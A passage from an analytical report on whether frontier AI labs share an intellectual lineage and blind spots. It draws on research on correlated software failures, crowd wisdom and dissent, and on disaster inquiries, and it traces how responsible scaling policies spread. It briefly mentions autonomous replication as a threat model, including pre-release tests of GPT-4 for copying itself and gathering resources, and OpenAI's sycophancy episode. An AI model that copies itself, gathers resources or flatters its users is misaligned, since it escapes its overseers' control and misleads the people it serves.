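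Majority voting still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they did not conclude that the method was useless. On average, a single program failed about 7 times in 10,000, and a majority vote among three failed about 4 times in 100,000, a roughly 17-fold improvement. Their figures imply that the improvement would have been more than 600-fold if the failures had been independent. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have greatly overestimated the system's safety, although adding more programs would still have been the right decision.

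Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to make 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the screening. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical error, calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language often made no difference, as 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

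Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of the benefit came from outvoting the worst programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group of three. However, programs that shared the common geometrical mistake could still outvote a correct one. Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data and related models among the possible reasons for shared faults, so their experiment, like the original, cannot separate the effect of shared lineage from that of the problem's difficulty.

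### Seeing other people's answers

Those students worked in isolation, whereas AI labs read one another's safety frameworks. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied how people's estimates change when they can see what others think. They put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12. Each group answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006 (198), and each person gave five successive estimates per question. On two questions they saw nobody else's answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's individual estimates. The researchers paid participants only for accuracy, so nobody earned anything by agreeing.

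When people could see others' answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The right answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. The researchers measured this by counting the estimates on each side of the truth and taking the smaller number, which can be at most six in a group of twelve. Seeing others' answers lowered this number by about one. People also became more confident. An official who consulted such a group would have heard more agreement and certainty without getting a better answer.

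Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the group's error did fall slightly, especially when people saw the average. That may have been luck. Most people had guessed too low, but a few enormous guesses pulled the average far above the truth, so moving toward it took them in the right direction. Individuals also improved on average. By Page's diversity prediction theorem, if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the members' average error must have fallen too. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) reports that individuals nearly always improve after exchanging views, even when the group gets worse.

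Later studies disagree about whether social influence makes groups less accurate. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) calls the Zurich result surprising, because earlier work had found that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments made estimates more accurate. Becker and Brackbill reported in 2017 that social influence reliably improved a group's judgement when no member had much more influence than the rest. But *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, which drew on more than 500,000 responses from nearly 2,000 people, found that social influence sometimes led to herding and made the crowd less accurate.

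Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for the conflict in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of social influence depended on the initial guesses. If a few guesses are far too high, as often happens when people estimate large numbers, a simple average is inaccurate, and giving some people extra influence tends to help. If the guesses spread evenly around a central value, equal influence works better. They conclude that no one pattern of influence is best for every problem. Seeing a rival's threat list could therefore make a lab's own list better or worse.

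### Dissenters, real and appointed

Committees can also fail when their members know enough between them but don't put it together. Psychologists study this with a "hidden profile", a puzzle in which each member has only part of the evidence and that part points to the wrong answer. In a 1985 study by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were spread among the members. Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if their members disagreed at the start, but found no such benefit. Groups given conflicting evidence chose the best option 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose evidence all pointed to the same wrong option.

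Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tried again with a cleaner design. Groups of three students had to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. One candidate was clearly the best on the full evidence, with seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student saw only part of this, and in that part the best candidate looked worse than the others. The researchers asked the students which candidate they preferred before the discussion, then used the answers to form groups with different amounts of disagreement. They analysed 135 groups:

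| Members' views before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had the full evidence | 19 | 100% |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed and one person was right | 42 | 62% |

Even dissenters who were wrong seem to have helped. Groups that started out disagreeing talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that started out unanimous. Groups with one dissenter succeeded as often as groups in which all three members held different views.

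The benefit of a mistaken dissenter is the less certain part of this result. The difference between 7% and 26% was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and about three-quarters of the groups with a mistaken dissenter still chose badly. Having someone who was right had a much stronger effect, but the researchers could not assign that role entirely at random because it required students who already preferred the best candidate. These students may have differed from the rest in other ways.

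The participants in this experiment were students at one university who disagreed after studying slightly different sets of facts, so disagreement did not require different backgrounds. People trained by the same mentors could disagree just as usefully if they had worked on different problems. A team with varied backgrounds would gain little if its members had already settled on the same answer.

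Some organisations try to create disagreement by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the group's preferred option. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this could replace someone who really disagrees. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to believe the case they were making, and one known to believe the opposite. The sincere dissenter was better than all three at stimulating good ideas. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

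Appointed critics are still better than none. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews which found that devil's advocates and similar techniques improve group decisions. They also point out that studies of dissent such as Nemeth's often measure how individuals think after they meet a dissenting view, not whether a group that debates it makes a better decision. Nemeth's comparison suggests that a safety team's red team (people assigned to attack a plan or a system) should include some who really doubt the plan, but it does not show that such a red team would catch more dangers.

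### Forecasters who would not converge

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament on threats to humanity, a topic closer to the labs' own subject. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues described it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made their own forecasts, then debated them in teams, with rewards for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

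By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of argument had barely narrowed the gap. About four in ten of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with about one in ten superforecasters. This difference fits the idea that communities shape beliefs about AI risk, but people already worried about AI may also be more likely to attend.

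In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people for a longer discussion of AI alone. Half were experts worried about AI, and half were sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They were asked to work out why they disagreed and which events by 2030 would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported that the worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. One of the most informative events they identified was an outside evaluator finding that AI systems could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. Even learning whether that had happened would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of AI doing severe harm to humanity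 in that time, and the worried group gave 40%.

AI progress soon overtook the nearer-term forecasts. In 2022 the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In a review that year, the institute found that across this question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%. Across all the subjects in the tournament, though, the two groups' short-term forecasts were about equally accurate. There was also no clear link between people's short-term accuracy and how much they feared extinction, so these results cannot settle who was right about the long run.

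Both groups underestimated AI progress, even though they shared little intellectual background and had spent months challenging each other. The group with more ties to effective altruism made the smaller error, which complicates the case against the labs' intellectual community.

### Two inquiries after disasters

Official inquiries can examine real institutions with money and reputations at stake, but they start with a known failure and work backwards. The International Monetary Fund's Independent Evaluation Office did this in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), which covered 2004 to 2007. The fund's duties include warning member countries about economic dangers, but it had given little warning of the crisis and had even praised the light regulation and financial innovation of the United States and Britain.

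The evaluators blamed a "high degree of groupthink" among economists who had similar training and a shared worldview. They reported that staff believed markets would largely discipline themselves, thought a major crisis in a rich country was unlikely, and relied on economic models that included little about banks. The evaluators based this on internal documents, interviews and staff surveys. They also found that staff had little incentive to voice contrary views, and that the fund deferred to the large central banks' expertise.

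The fund's staff warned repeatedly about trade imbalances and a sudden fall in the dollar, but paid much less attention to weaknesses inside the financial system. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the fund's chief economist, publicly warned that financial innovation might have made the world riskier, but the fund's main publications did not follow up the warning. By the strict definition, the fund did not have a complete blind spot, since one of its most senior economists had seen the danger.

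It is hard to tell how much groupthink contributed to the IMF missing the crisis. Many banks, regulators and universities missed it too, and the evaluators had no similar institution with a more varied staff to compare the IMF with. Hindsight may also have led interviewees to remember more pressure to conform than they felt at the time. The fund faced other obstacles, including political pressure from powerful member countries. The United States did not let it fully assess the US financial system until after the crisis, and a team with more varied training would have faced the same obstacle.

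In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The parliament's commission on the disaster, led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, interviewed 1,167 people and in 2012 called the accident "profoundly manmade". It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. The regulators relied on the industry's expertise and shared its wish to keep the plants running, so they did not force it to prepare for a worst-case accident.

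The commission found that TEPCO and its regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's site could knock out all its power. In 2008 TEPCO staff estimated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, far above the 5.7 metres the company had prepared for. TEPCO asked outside engineers to study the question further and did not build new defences in time. The people responsible had considered the threat and put off acting on it, so this was not a blind spot.

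In his introduction to the English edition, Kurokawa went further and traced the disaster to Japanese habits of obedience and group loyalty. This explanation is much weaker. The Onagawa nuclear plant, owned by another Japanese company, was closer to the earthquake's epicentre but stood on higher ground and shut down safely. Any national habits the two companies shared did not lead them to the same decision about the height of their sites.

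Courts later disagreed about how clear the danger had been. Prosecutors argued that TEPCO's executives should have acted on the 2008 estimate, which drew on a 2002 government earthquake assessment. The judges in the criminal case doubted that the assessment was reliable enough to require the executives to stop operating the plant, and in March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of two former vice-presidents. An accurate estimate is easier to recognize after a disaster than before it, when it is one of many warnings, most of which come to nothing.

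### What carries over to AI labs

Knight and Leveson could check results against a reference program, and Lorenz could use official statistics, but nothing comparable exists for catastrophes that have not happened. Aviation engineers face a milder version of this problem. Knight and Leveson note that American regulators expect critical systems on airliners to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Testing one system for that long would take more than 100,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot establish independent failure at such high levels of reliability. Critics who say that the labs would all suffer the same catastrophe therefore lack direct evidence, and so do labs that trust their rivals to catch what they miss. Smaller failures happen often enough to count,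 but they may not predict catastrophes.

The programming experiments suggest that labs should not rely only on keeping teams separate. A second team that repeats a risk assessment from scratch may get stuck at the same difficult step as the first. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers search for ways in which redundant parts could fail together, then change the designs to remove them. A lab could likewise ask outside reviewers to use a different method from its own.

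The benefits of dissent carry over best to a lab where someone already knows about the danger. OpenAI's sycophancy episode partly resembled a hidden profile, because several people had doubts that more debate before the launch might have brought together. If nobody at a lab has the relevant knowledge, its staff can debate at length without finding the threat, and the lab needs outsiders who know things its staff don't.

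Money is a larger obstacle to applying these findings. The students in Zurich earned more for being right and nothing for agreeing, and those choosing a pilot had no reason to prefer a bad one. Staff at a lab may have to delay a profitable product if they take a warning seriously. TEPCO's position was closer to that of a lab. Its own engineers had warned it, and a more varied staff would not have reduced the cost of a sea wall.

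A direct test of the charge against the labs would change people's intellectual background while keeping everything else the same, and none of these studies did that. The forecasting tournament came closest because its two groups had different ties and skills, but the participants had chosen their own backgrounds. A lab that replaced some of its insiders with sceptical generalists would probably hear more real disagreement, but in 2022 it would also have got worse forecasts of how fast AI would improve.

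## Where lab leaders, safety teams and the first safety framework came from

Before they ran competing companies, the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic read some of the same books and knew some of the same people, but they came from quite different professions. The best evidence of influence is a document that people wrote together or in which they thank someone for an idea. A shared friend or conference shows only that they could have influenced each other.

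### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had the closest ties to the small group then worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to *Machine Super Intelligence*, Upcoming's notice for a talk he gave in London, Legg earned his doctorate in 2008 under Marcus Hutter, who devised a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent machine. He then won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute prize. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was formerly called the Singularity Institute.

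One question on the programme was whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea. Legg gave the talk to about 50 people on Halloween 2009. Wood reported in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009) that it ended with a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

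Hassabis also had links to this group, but they reveal less about his beliefs. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *DeepMind and Google* opens with his August 2010 talk near San Francisco on ways to build artificial general intelligence. He gave it at the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute organised. LittleSis, a public database of connections among powerful people, records that Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference and won his backing for DeepMind. This is good evidence of how the company got funding, but not of where Hassabis got his ideas.

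Much of Hassabis's background had nothing to do with Yudkowsky's circle. Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026) describes him as a child of immigrants in North London who was a chess prodigy by age five and a gifted programmer in his teens. He went on to design video games and took a doctorate in neuroscience. His Stanford HAI profile, *Demis Hassabis*, describes DeepMind as a "neuroscience-inspired" company. In a LessWrong *Book review* of the biography, the reviewer sees a tension between Hassabis's wish to be a pure scientist and his identification with Ender Wiggin, a boy in a science-fiction novel who commands a war against aliens. Suleyman left Oxford, helped start a telephone helpline for young Muslims and worked on policy for the mayor of London.

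### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders, who announced the company in December 2015, included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. At least two of them had read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Musk recommended it in August 2014, warning that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that it was the best thing he had seen on the subject.

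Altman's acknowledgements are more informative than his reading. For comments on drafts of that post and its sequel, he thanked Dario Amodei (who later co-founded Anthropic), Holden Karnofsky (who later helped develop the first safety frameworks) and Luke Muehlhauser (who ran MIRI at the time), among others. The acknowledgement doesn't show what they changed. In 2023 Altman also said Yudkowsky had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

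Rivalry with Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, also motivated the founders. In a May 2015 email made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Bostrom's book can help explain why the founders were worried, but it does not fully explain why they started a lab, since a reader might have decided not to build such systems at all.

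Altman had founded Loopt, a location-sharing start-up, and run Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Sutskever, a neural-network researcher, had trained under Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto and worked at Google.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has the most direct ties to another lab, because its founders all came from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, trained as a physicist and wrote his doctoral thesis on networks of neurons. He worked at Baidu and Google before he joined OpenAI in 2016. His co-founders include Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, and Jack Clark, a former technology journalist.

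The group left OpenAI around the end of 2020. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or its move into selling products. He said they had their own vision of how to develop AI safely, and that pursuing it elsewhere was more productive than arguing with someone else's vision. Years of shared work did not prevent a serious disagreement about how to build advanced AI safely, but both sides continued to build it.

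Joint papers are firmer evidence of shared ideas than job histories. Amodei wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with several researchers, including Chris Olah, who like him later helped found Anthropic; John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI; and Paul Christiano, who soon joined OpenAI. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and Legg, a founder of DeepMind, wrote a paper with others on training AI systems from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. This was an early form of the method that later helped make ChatGPT usable.

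The personal ties were also close. When Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, its executive director at the time. Karnofsky was engaged to, and has since married, Amodei's sister Daniela, who is now Anthropic's president.

### Meta and xAI

xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, is a poor example of a company with separate origins. Musk had invested in DeepMind and co-founded OpenAI, and he had been warning about superintelligence for almost a decade.

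Meta is a better contrast. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until 2025, publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatened human existence. He had met the people who disagreed. In 2017 he spoke at the Future of Life Institute's conference at Asilomar in California, where Hassabis and Bostrom also spoke. The list of speakers alone might therefore wrongly suggest that he shared the concern about existential risk.

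Meta's and xAI's safety frameworks differ as the lineage argument predicts. METR's 2025 comparison of company policies lists cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons under Meta, and adds loss of control under xAI. But the pattern does not hold more widely. Naver, a South Korean internet company outside these circles, covers loss of control, while OpenAI's 2025 framework did not make it a tracked category.

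### Who devised responsible scaling policies

The origins of the first safety framework are better documented than those of most of the leaders' beliefs. The framework began at ARC Evals, which later became METR. At the time, ARC Evals was part of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leading OpenAI's language-model alignment team.

In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR set out the if-then approach and asked each developer to explain how outsiders could check that it kept its commitments. METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language.

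METR hoped the idea would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Each side could accept a pause that depended on test results, because each expected the tests to support its own view. METR also included an escape clause that let a developer continue if it thought its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks. The developer had to have tried everything else, including pressing for regulation, and had to admit openly that continuing was not safe.

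Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls working with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch responsible scaling policies. He says he wanted to push companies to prepare safeguards urgently, try out practices that regulators could later require, and work toward "consensus and common knowledge" about AI risks and ways to reduce them. A voluntary pause in AI development was not a core goal, although many critics assumed it was.

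Karnofsky and METR wanted companies to link dangerous capabilities to explicit threat models and to agree on when those capabilities had appeared. Companies would be learning from evidence if new test results led them to agree, but if they agreed only because they had all adopted the same proposal, they would not be thinking independently and their agreement would add little evidence that they were right.

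Karnofsky thinks the policies had some success here. As models did better on tests of dangerous capabilities, companies acknowledged greater risk and invested more in safeguards. Anthropic was gloomier the same month. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly did not happen because the test results were ambiguous.

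Karnofsky now believes he and METR were wrong to imagine a single "risk line" that everyone would recognise. More than nine months after Anthropic introduced its precautionary safeguards in May 2025, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He also says the original requirements came from abstract reasoning about what would make AI safe. He had assumed that companies would object to anything unachievable and could easily revise their policies, but people came to regard Anthropic's policy as a hard commitment.

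Karnofsky has a stake in the history he recounts. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, joined full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 revision. His account is strong evidence about his own role and aims but weaker evidence about everyone else's, and he says he speaks only for himself.

### How the idea spread

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, according to its *Responsible Capability Scaling*. That was a week before METR's post, but Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating the broader framework, which it said "inspired our approach". It also thanked the group for its expertise in testing whether models could act autonomously. This acknowledgement proves that ARC Evals influenced Anthropic's policy. Anthropic also drew on work outside the AI safety community, loosely modelling its safety levels on the US government's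 biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials.

The British government helped the idea spread. In September 2023, before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, it asked leading companies for their safety policies. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) announced the replies on 27 October. The same day, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to nine practices that began with "responsible capability scaling". The guide recommended the same if-then approach. The government's request gave even companies that had never heard of METR a reason to write a policy, though the guide was not legally binding.

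That request was not wholly independent of the AI safety community. According to *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a UK government progress report from early September, the advisory board included Christiano and the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The taskforce's partners included ARC Evals, a cybersecurity firm and a non-profit working on collective governance. Christiano and ARC Evals therefore had access to officials, but their roles don't show who wrote the guide. The government said it had consulted research institutes, companies and civil society. Transformer later named METR, Christiano, Karnofsky and the British government among the pioneers of the idea.

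Outside influence on OpenAI's framework is less clear than on Anthropic's. In its reply to the British government, OpenAI (2023) said it preferred the name "Preparedness Framework" because a model's capabilities can jump without a large increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. A joint board with Microsoft already approved releases of OpenAI's most capable models, and OpenAI said lessons from the board's review of GPT-4 would shape the new framework. OpenAI had also let Christiano's Alignment Research Center test GPT-4 before release for the ability to copy itself and gather resources. Early versions were ineffective at this.

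In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI recognised "other organizations" for publishing responsible scaling policies and linked to the ARC Evals post. This shows that OpenAI knew of the proposal and approved of it, but not how much the company took from it. OpenAI made persuasion one of its four main risk categories, although METR had not used it as a main example. Aleksander Mądry, who headed the team responsible, was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology known for research on how small changes to an input can fool an AI model. "We really need to have science," he said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). In his *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), written for a US Senate forum, he credited much of the company's understanding to iterative deployment, which means releasing models in stages and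 learning from how people use them.

Google DeepMind recorded its sources more fully. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the framework followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's term. A footnote in the *Frontier Safety Framework* itself cites the government's guide, METR's post and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. The acknowledgements thank METR for its expertise and list Hassabis and Legg among the leaders of the work.

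Even so, anyone who tried to predict the contents of Google DeepMind's first safety framework from Legg's biography would have been wrong. Legg had been warning about superintelligent machines since before he co-founded the company, yet the framework dealt mainly with how people might misuse AI and left "misaligned AI", meaning systems that act against people, to future versions. The omission was not a blind spot, since the document names the risk, and Dragan and colleagues intended the framework to complement the company's separate alignment research.

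Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, the idea spread to companies with no known personal ties to its inventors. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. They included Samsung, IBM, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, as a last resort, not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them. From then on, a company could have a framework derived from METR's without employing anyone who had learned about AI risk from METR's founders.

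### From common ancestry to common belief

An unusual threat that appears in several documents is better evidence of a shared origin than a threat any careful company would list, such as biological weapons. One example is autonomous replication, in which an AI system acquires money and computers and uses them to run copies of itself. ARC Evals specialised in testing for it and used it as a main example in 2023. Anthropic thanked the group for help with such tests. OpenAI's first framework placed a model that could "survive and replicate in the wild" at its highest level of risk, and Google DeepMind's included a model that could run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

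This trail shows that a threat model spread among the labs, but they may have had good reasons to adopt it. It also did not become permanent, as by December 2025 METR listed autonomous replication among the threats that only some companies' policies covered. The threat model should have lasted longer if the labs had simply inherited their beliefs.

To show that shared intellectual origins explain a current belief, a critic would need to find the belief in the common source and show that people who learned from that source hold it more often than similar people who didn't learn from it. Evidence that people kept the belief despite contrary results would strengthen the case. Biographies alone can't rule out that people who were already worried about AI sought each other out.

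Some people with a common background also came to disagree. LeCun and Sutskever both trained under Hinton, LeCun as a postdoctoral researcher and Sutskever as a doctoral student. Sutskever later co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, while LeCun rejected the fears that motivated it. Yudkowsky opposes the race to build more capable AI systems, but some of the researchers his writings drew to AI risk now work at companies in that race.

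Responsible scaling policies divided LessWrong, the rationalist community's own forum, within weeks. The LessWrong index page *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023) lists posts titled "RSPs are pauses done right" and "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". METR edited its own post that October after readers worried that it was offering the policies as a substitute for regulation, and noted that its staff held varying views on pausing. These disputes weaken the claim that a shared background produces shared conclusions. They are weaker evidence against a shared blind spot, because people can disagree about how to handle a list of threats without asking what the list omits.

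Information security offers the best-documented case of one person's emphasis affecting a lab's priorities. In its 2023 post, METR called for strong protection of model weights, and it later found measures to protect them in eleven of twelve company policies. Karnofsky takes responsibility for his past emphasis on weight security. He still considers it extremely important, but worries that Anthropic's focus on it may have led the company to neglect many small improvements that protect against a wider range of attacks. If other companies made the same trade-off, they could all be weak in the same places. However, Karnofsky's account covers only Anthropic, and any company that has spent heavily on training a model has its own reasons to protect it from theft.

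## What hiring and funding records show

Founders set a lab's direction, but most of the people who test its models and design its safeguards joined later. How these people entered the field is easier to trace than what they believe, because training programmes count their graduates and foundations announce their grants.

### Learning the trade

Universities taught little AI safety until recently, so the field built its own training programmes. The largest is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months, mostly in Berkeley and London. It began with a pilot for about five people nominated from an introductory course, including Ryan Kidd, who now co-directs the programme. Kidd said 446 fellows had taken part in MATS in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety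 Research Community*. The podcast's host has donated to MATS, which also sponsors the show.

About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 MATS programme, and about 120 received offers (MATS, 2026). An AI model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and scored the rest. The top 600 or so could then apply to particular mentors, who ranked the candidates they wanted.

Connections seem to help applicants. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026) found that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one. Applicants with such referees probably also had more relevant experience, which could explain much of the gap. Among those who reached the final stage for hands-on technical research, having such a referee weakly predicted success, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

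References matter again when fellows look for jobs. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a candidate's strongest advantage was having worked directly with someone the employer trusted. Employers gave little weight to professors' letters because every professor praises their students highly. They were also cautious because they had few senior staff to supervise beginners. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was "just so much easier". This preference puts capable outsiders at a disadvantage, even if no employer intends it.

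MATS reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. This figure is best treated as an upper limit because, as MATS warns, its alumni survey is voluntary and more successful alumni are more likely to respond. The 80% includes lab staff, employees of non-profits and grant-funded independent researchers. A few alumni have helped make models more capable. In its 2024 survey, MATS listed two who worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

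Labs now run fellowships of their own. According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have taken part in its program since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time. Fellows spend four months on projects that Anthropic's researchers pitch and that fit the company's research priorities. Applicants don't need a doctorate, publications or previous work in machine learning. Successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity, but Anthropic looks for people who are already motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

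### How many safety staff came this way?

These figures all show where trainees went. The charge against the labs depends on what share of their safety staff came through these programmes, which is much harder to establish.

In September 2025, AI safety organisations employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. Some 600 worked on technical research and 500 on policy and other work. If MATS's 80% applied to all 446 fellows, about 357 would be working in AI safety, equal to nearly a third of the 2025 total. The true share is probably lower, because the 80% is likely too high and the 1,100 leaves out many academics and others whose employers do not describe their work as AI safety.

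Counts of the labs' own safety staff vary widely. Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarises the column's count as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including about 200 at OpenAI. The estimate of 1,100 for the whole field includes only 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI. The gap suggests that the two counts use different definitions of "safety".

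Even so, the labs' safety teams are small enough that a single programme can change them. For example, if 150 fellows had finished Anthropic's programme, the company would have hired more than 50 of them.

MATS found that frontier labs separate research on new safeguards from the work of putting them into products, where a safeguard must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The labs rely heavily on engineers they already employ for the product work, so people with ordinary software careers may build a safeguard that a former fellow devised. Shared training among safety researchers could therefore influence what the labs investigate more than how their products behave.

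### Changing employers

Senior researchers often move between labs, non-profits, funders and governments:

| Person | Career |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI; founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021; joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024 |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind; OpenAI from 2021; Anthropic from May 2024 |
| Jacob Hilton | OpenAI, 2018–2023; now runs the Alignment Research Center |
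| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI; DeepMind; the UK's AI Security Institute; now leads Resolution, a new alignment research organisation |
| Nicholas Carlini | Google DeepMind; Anthropic from March 2025 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy; Anthropic from January 2025 |

The same pattern holds at METR, which tests the labs' models. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and that it has hired people who used to work for the field's donors and recruiters. Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled such ties in good faith, and the ties help people share information quickly. But they also mean that someone reviewing a lab's work may be judging the work of a friend or former colleague.

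When a researcher moves between labs, that is good evidence that people at the new lab know how the old one thinks, but it does little to show that the two labs agree. Leike publicly complained when he left OpenAI that safety had taken second place to new products, so Anthropic hired someone who disagreed with OpenAI. A list of famous movers also leaves out everyone who stayed. To measure how closely staff movement connects the labs, a researcher would need complete employment histories for their safety teams, including people with no earlier ties to the field.

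### Who pays for safety research

Most of the organisations in this network outside the labs and governments depend on donations. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Longterm Wiki repeats an estimate of about $46 million for 2023, though that figure may not cover the same kinds of grant.

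Funding totals depend heavily on definitions. Transformer found that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into its programme on "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025, well under half of the $519 million in the donor's own totals for those two years.

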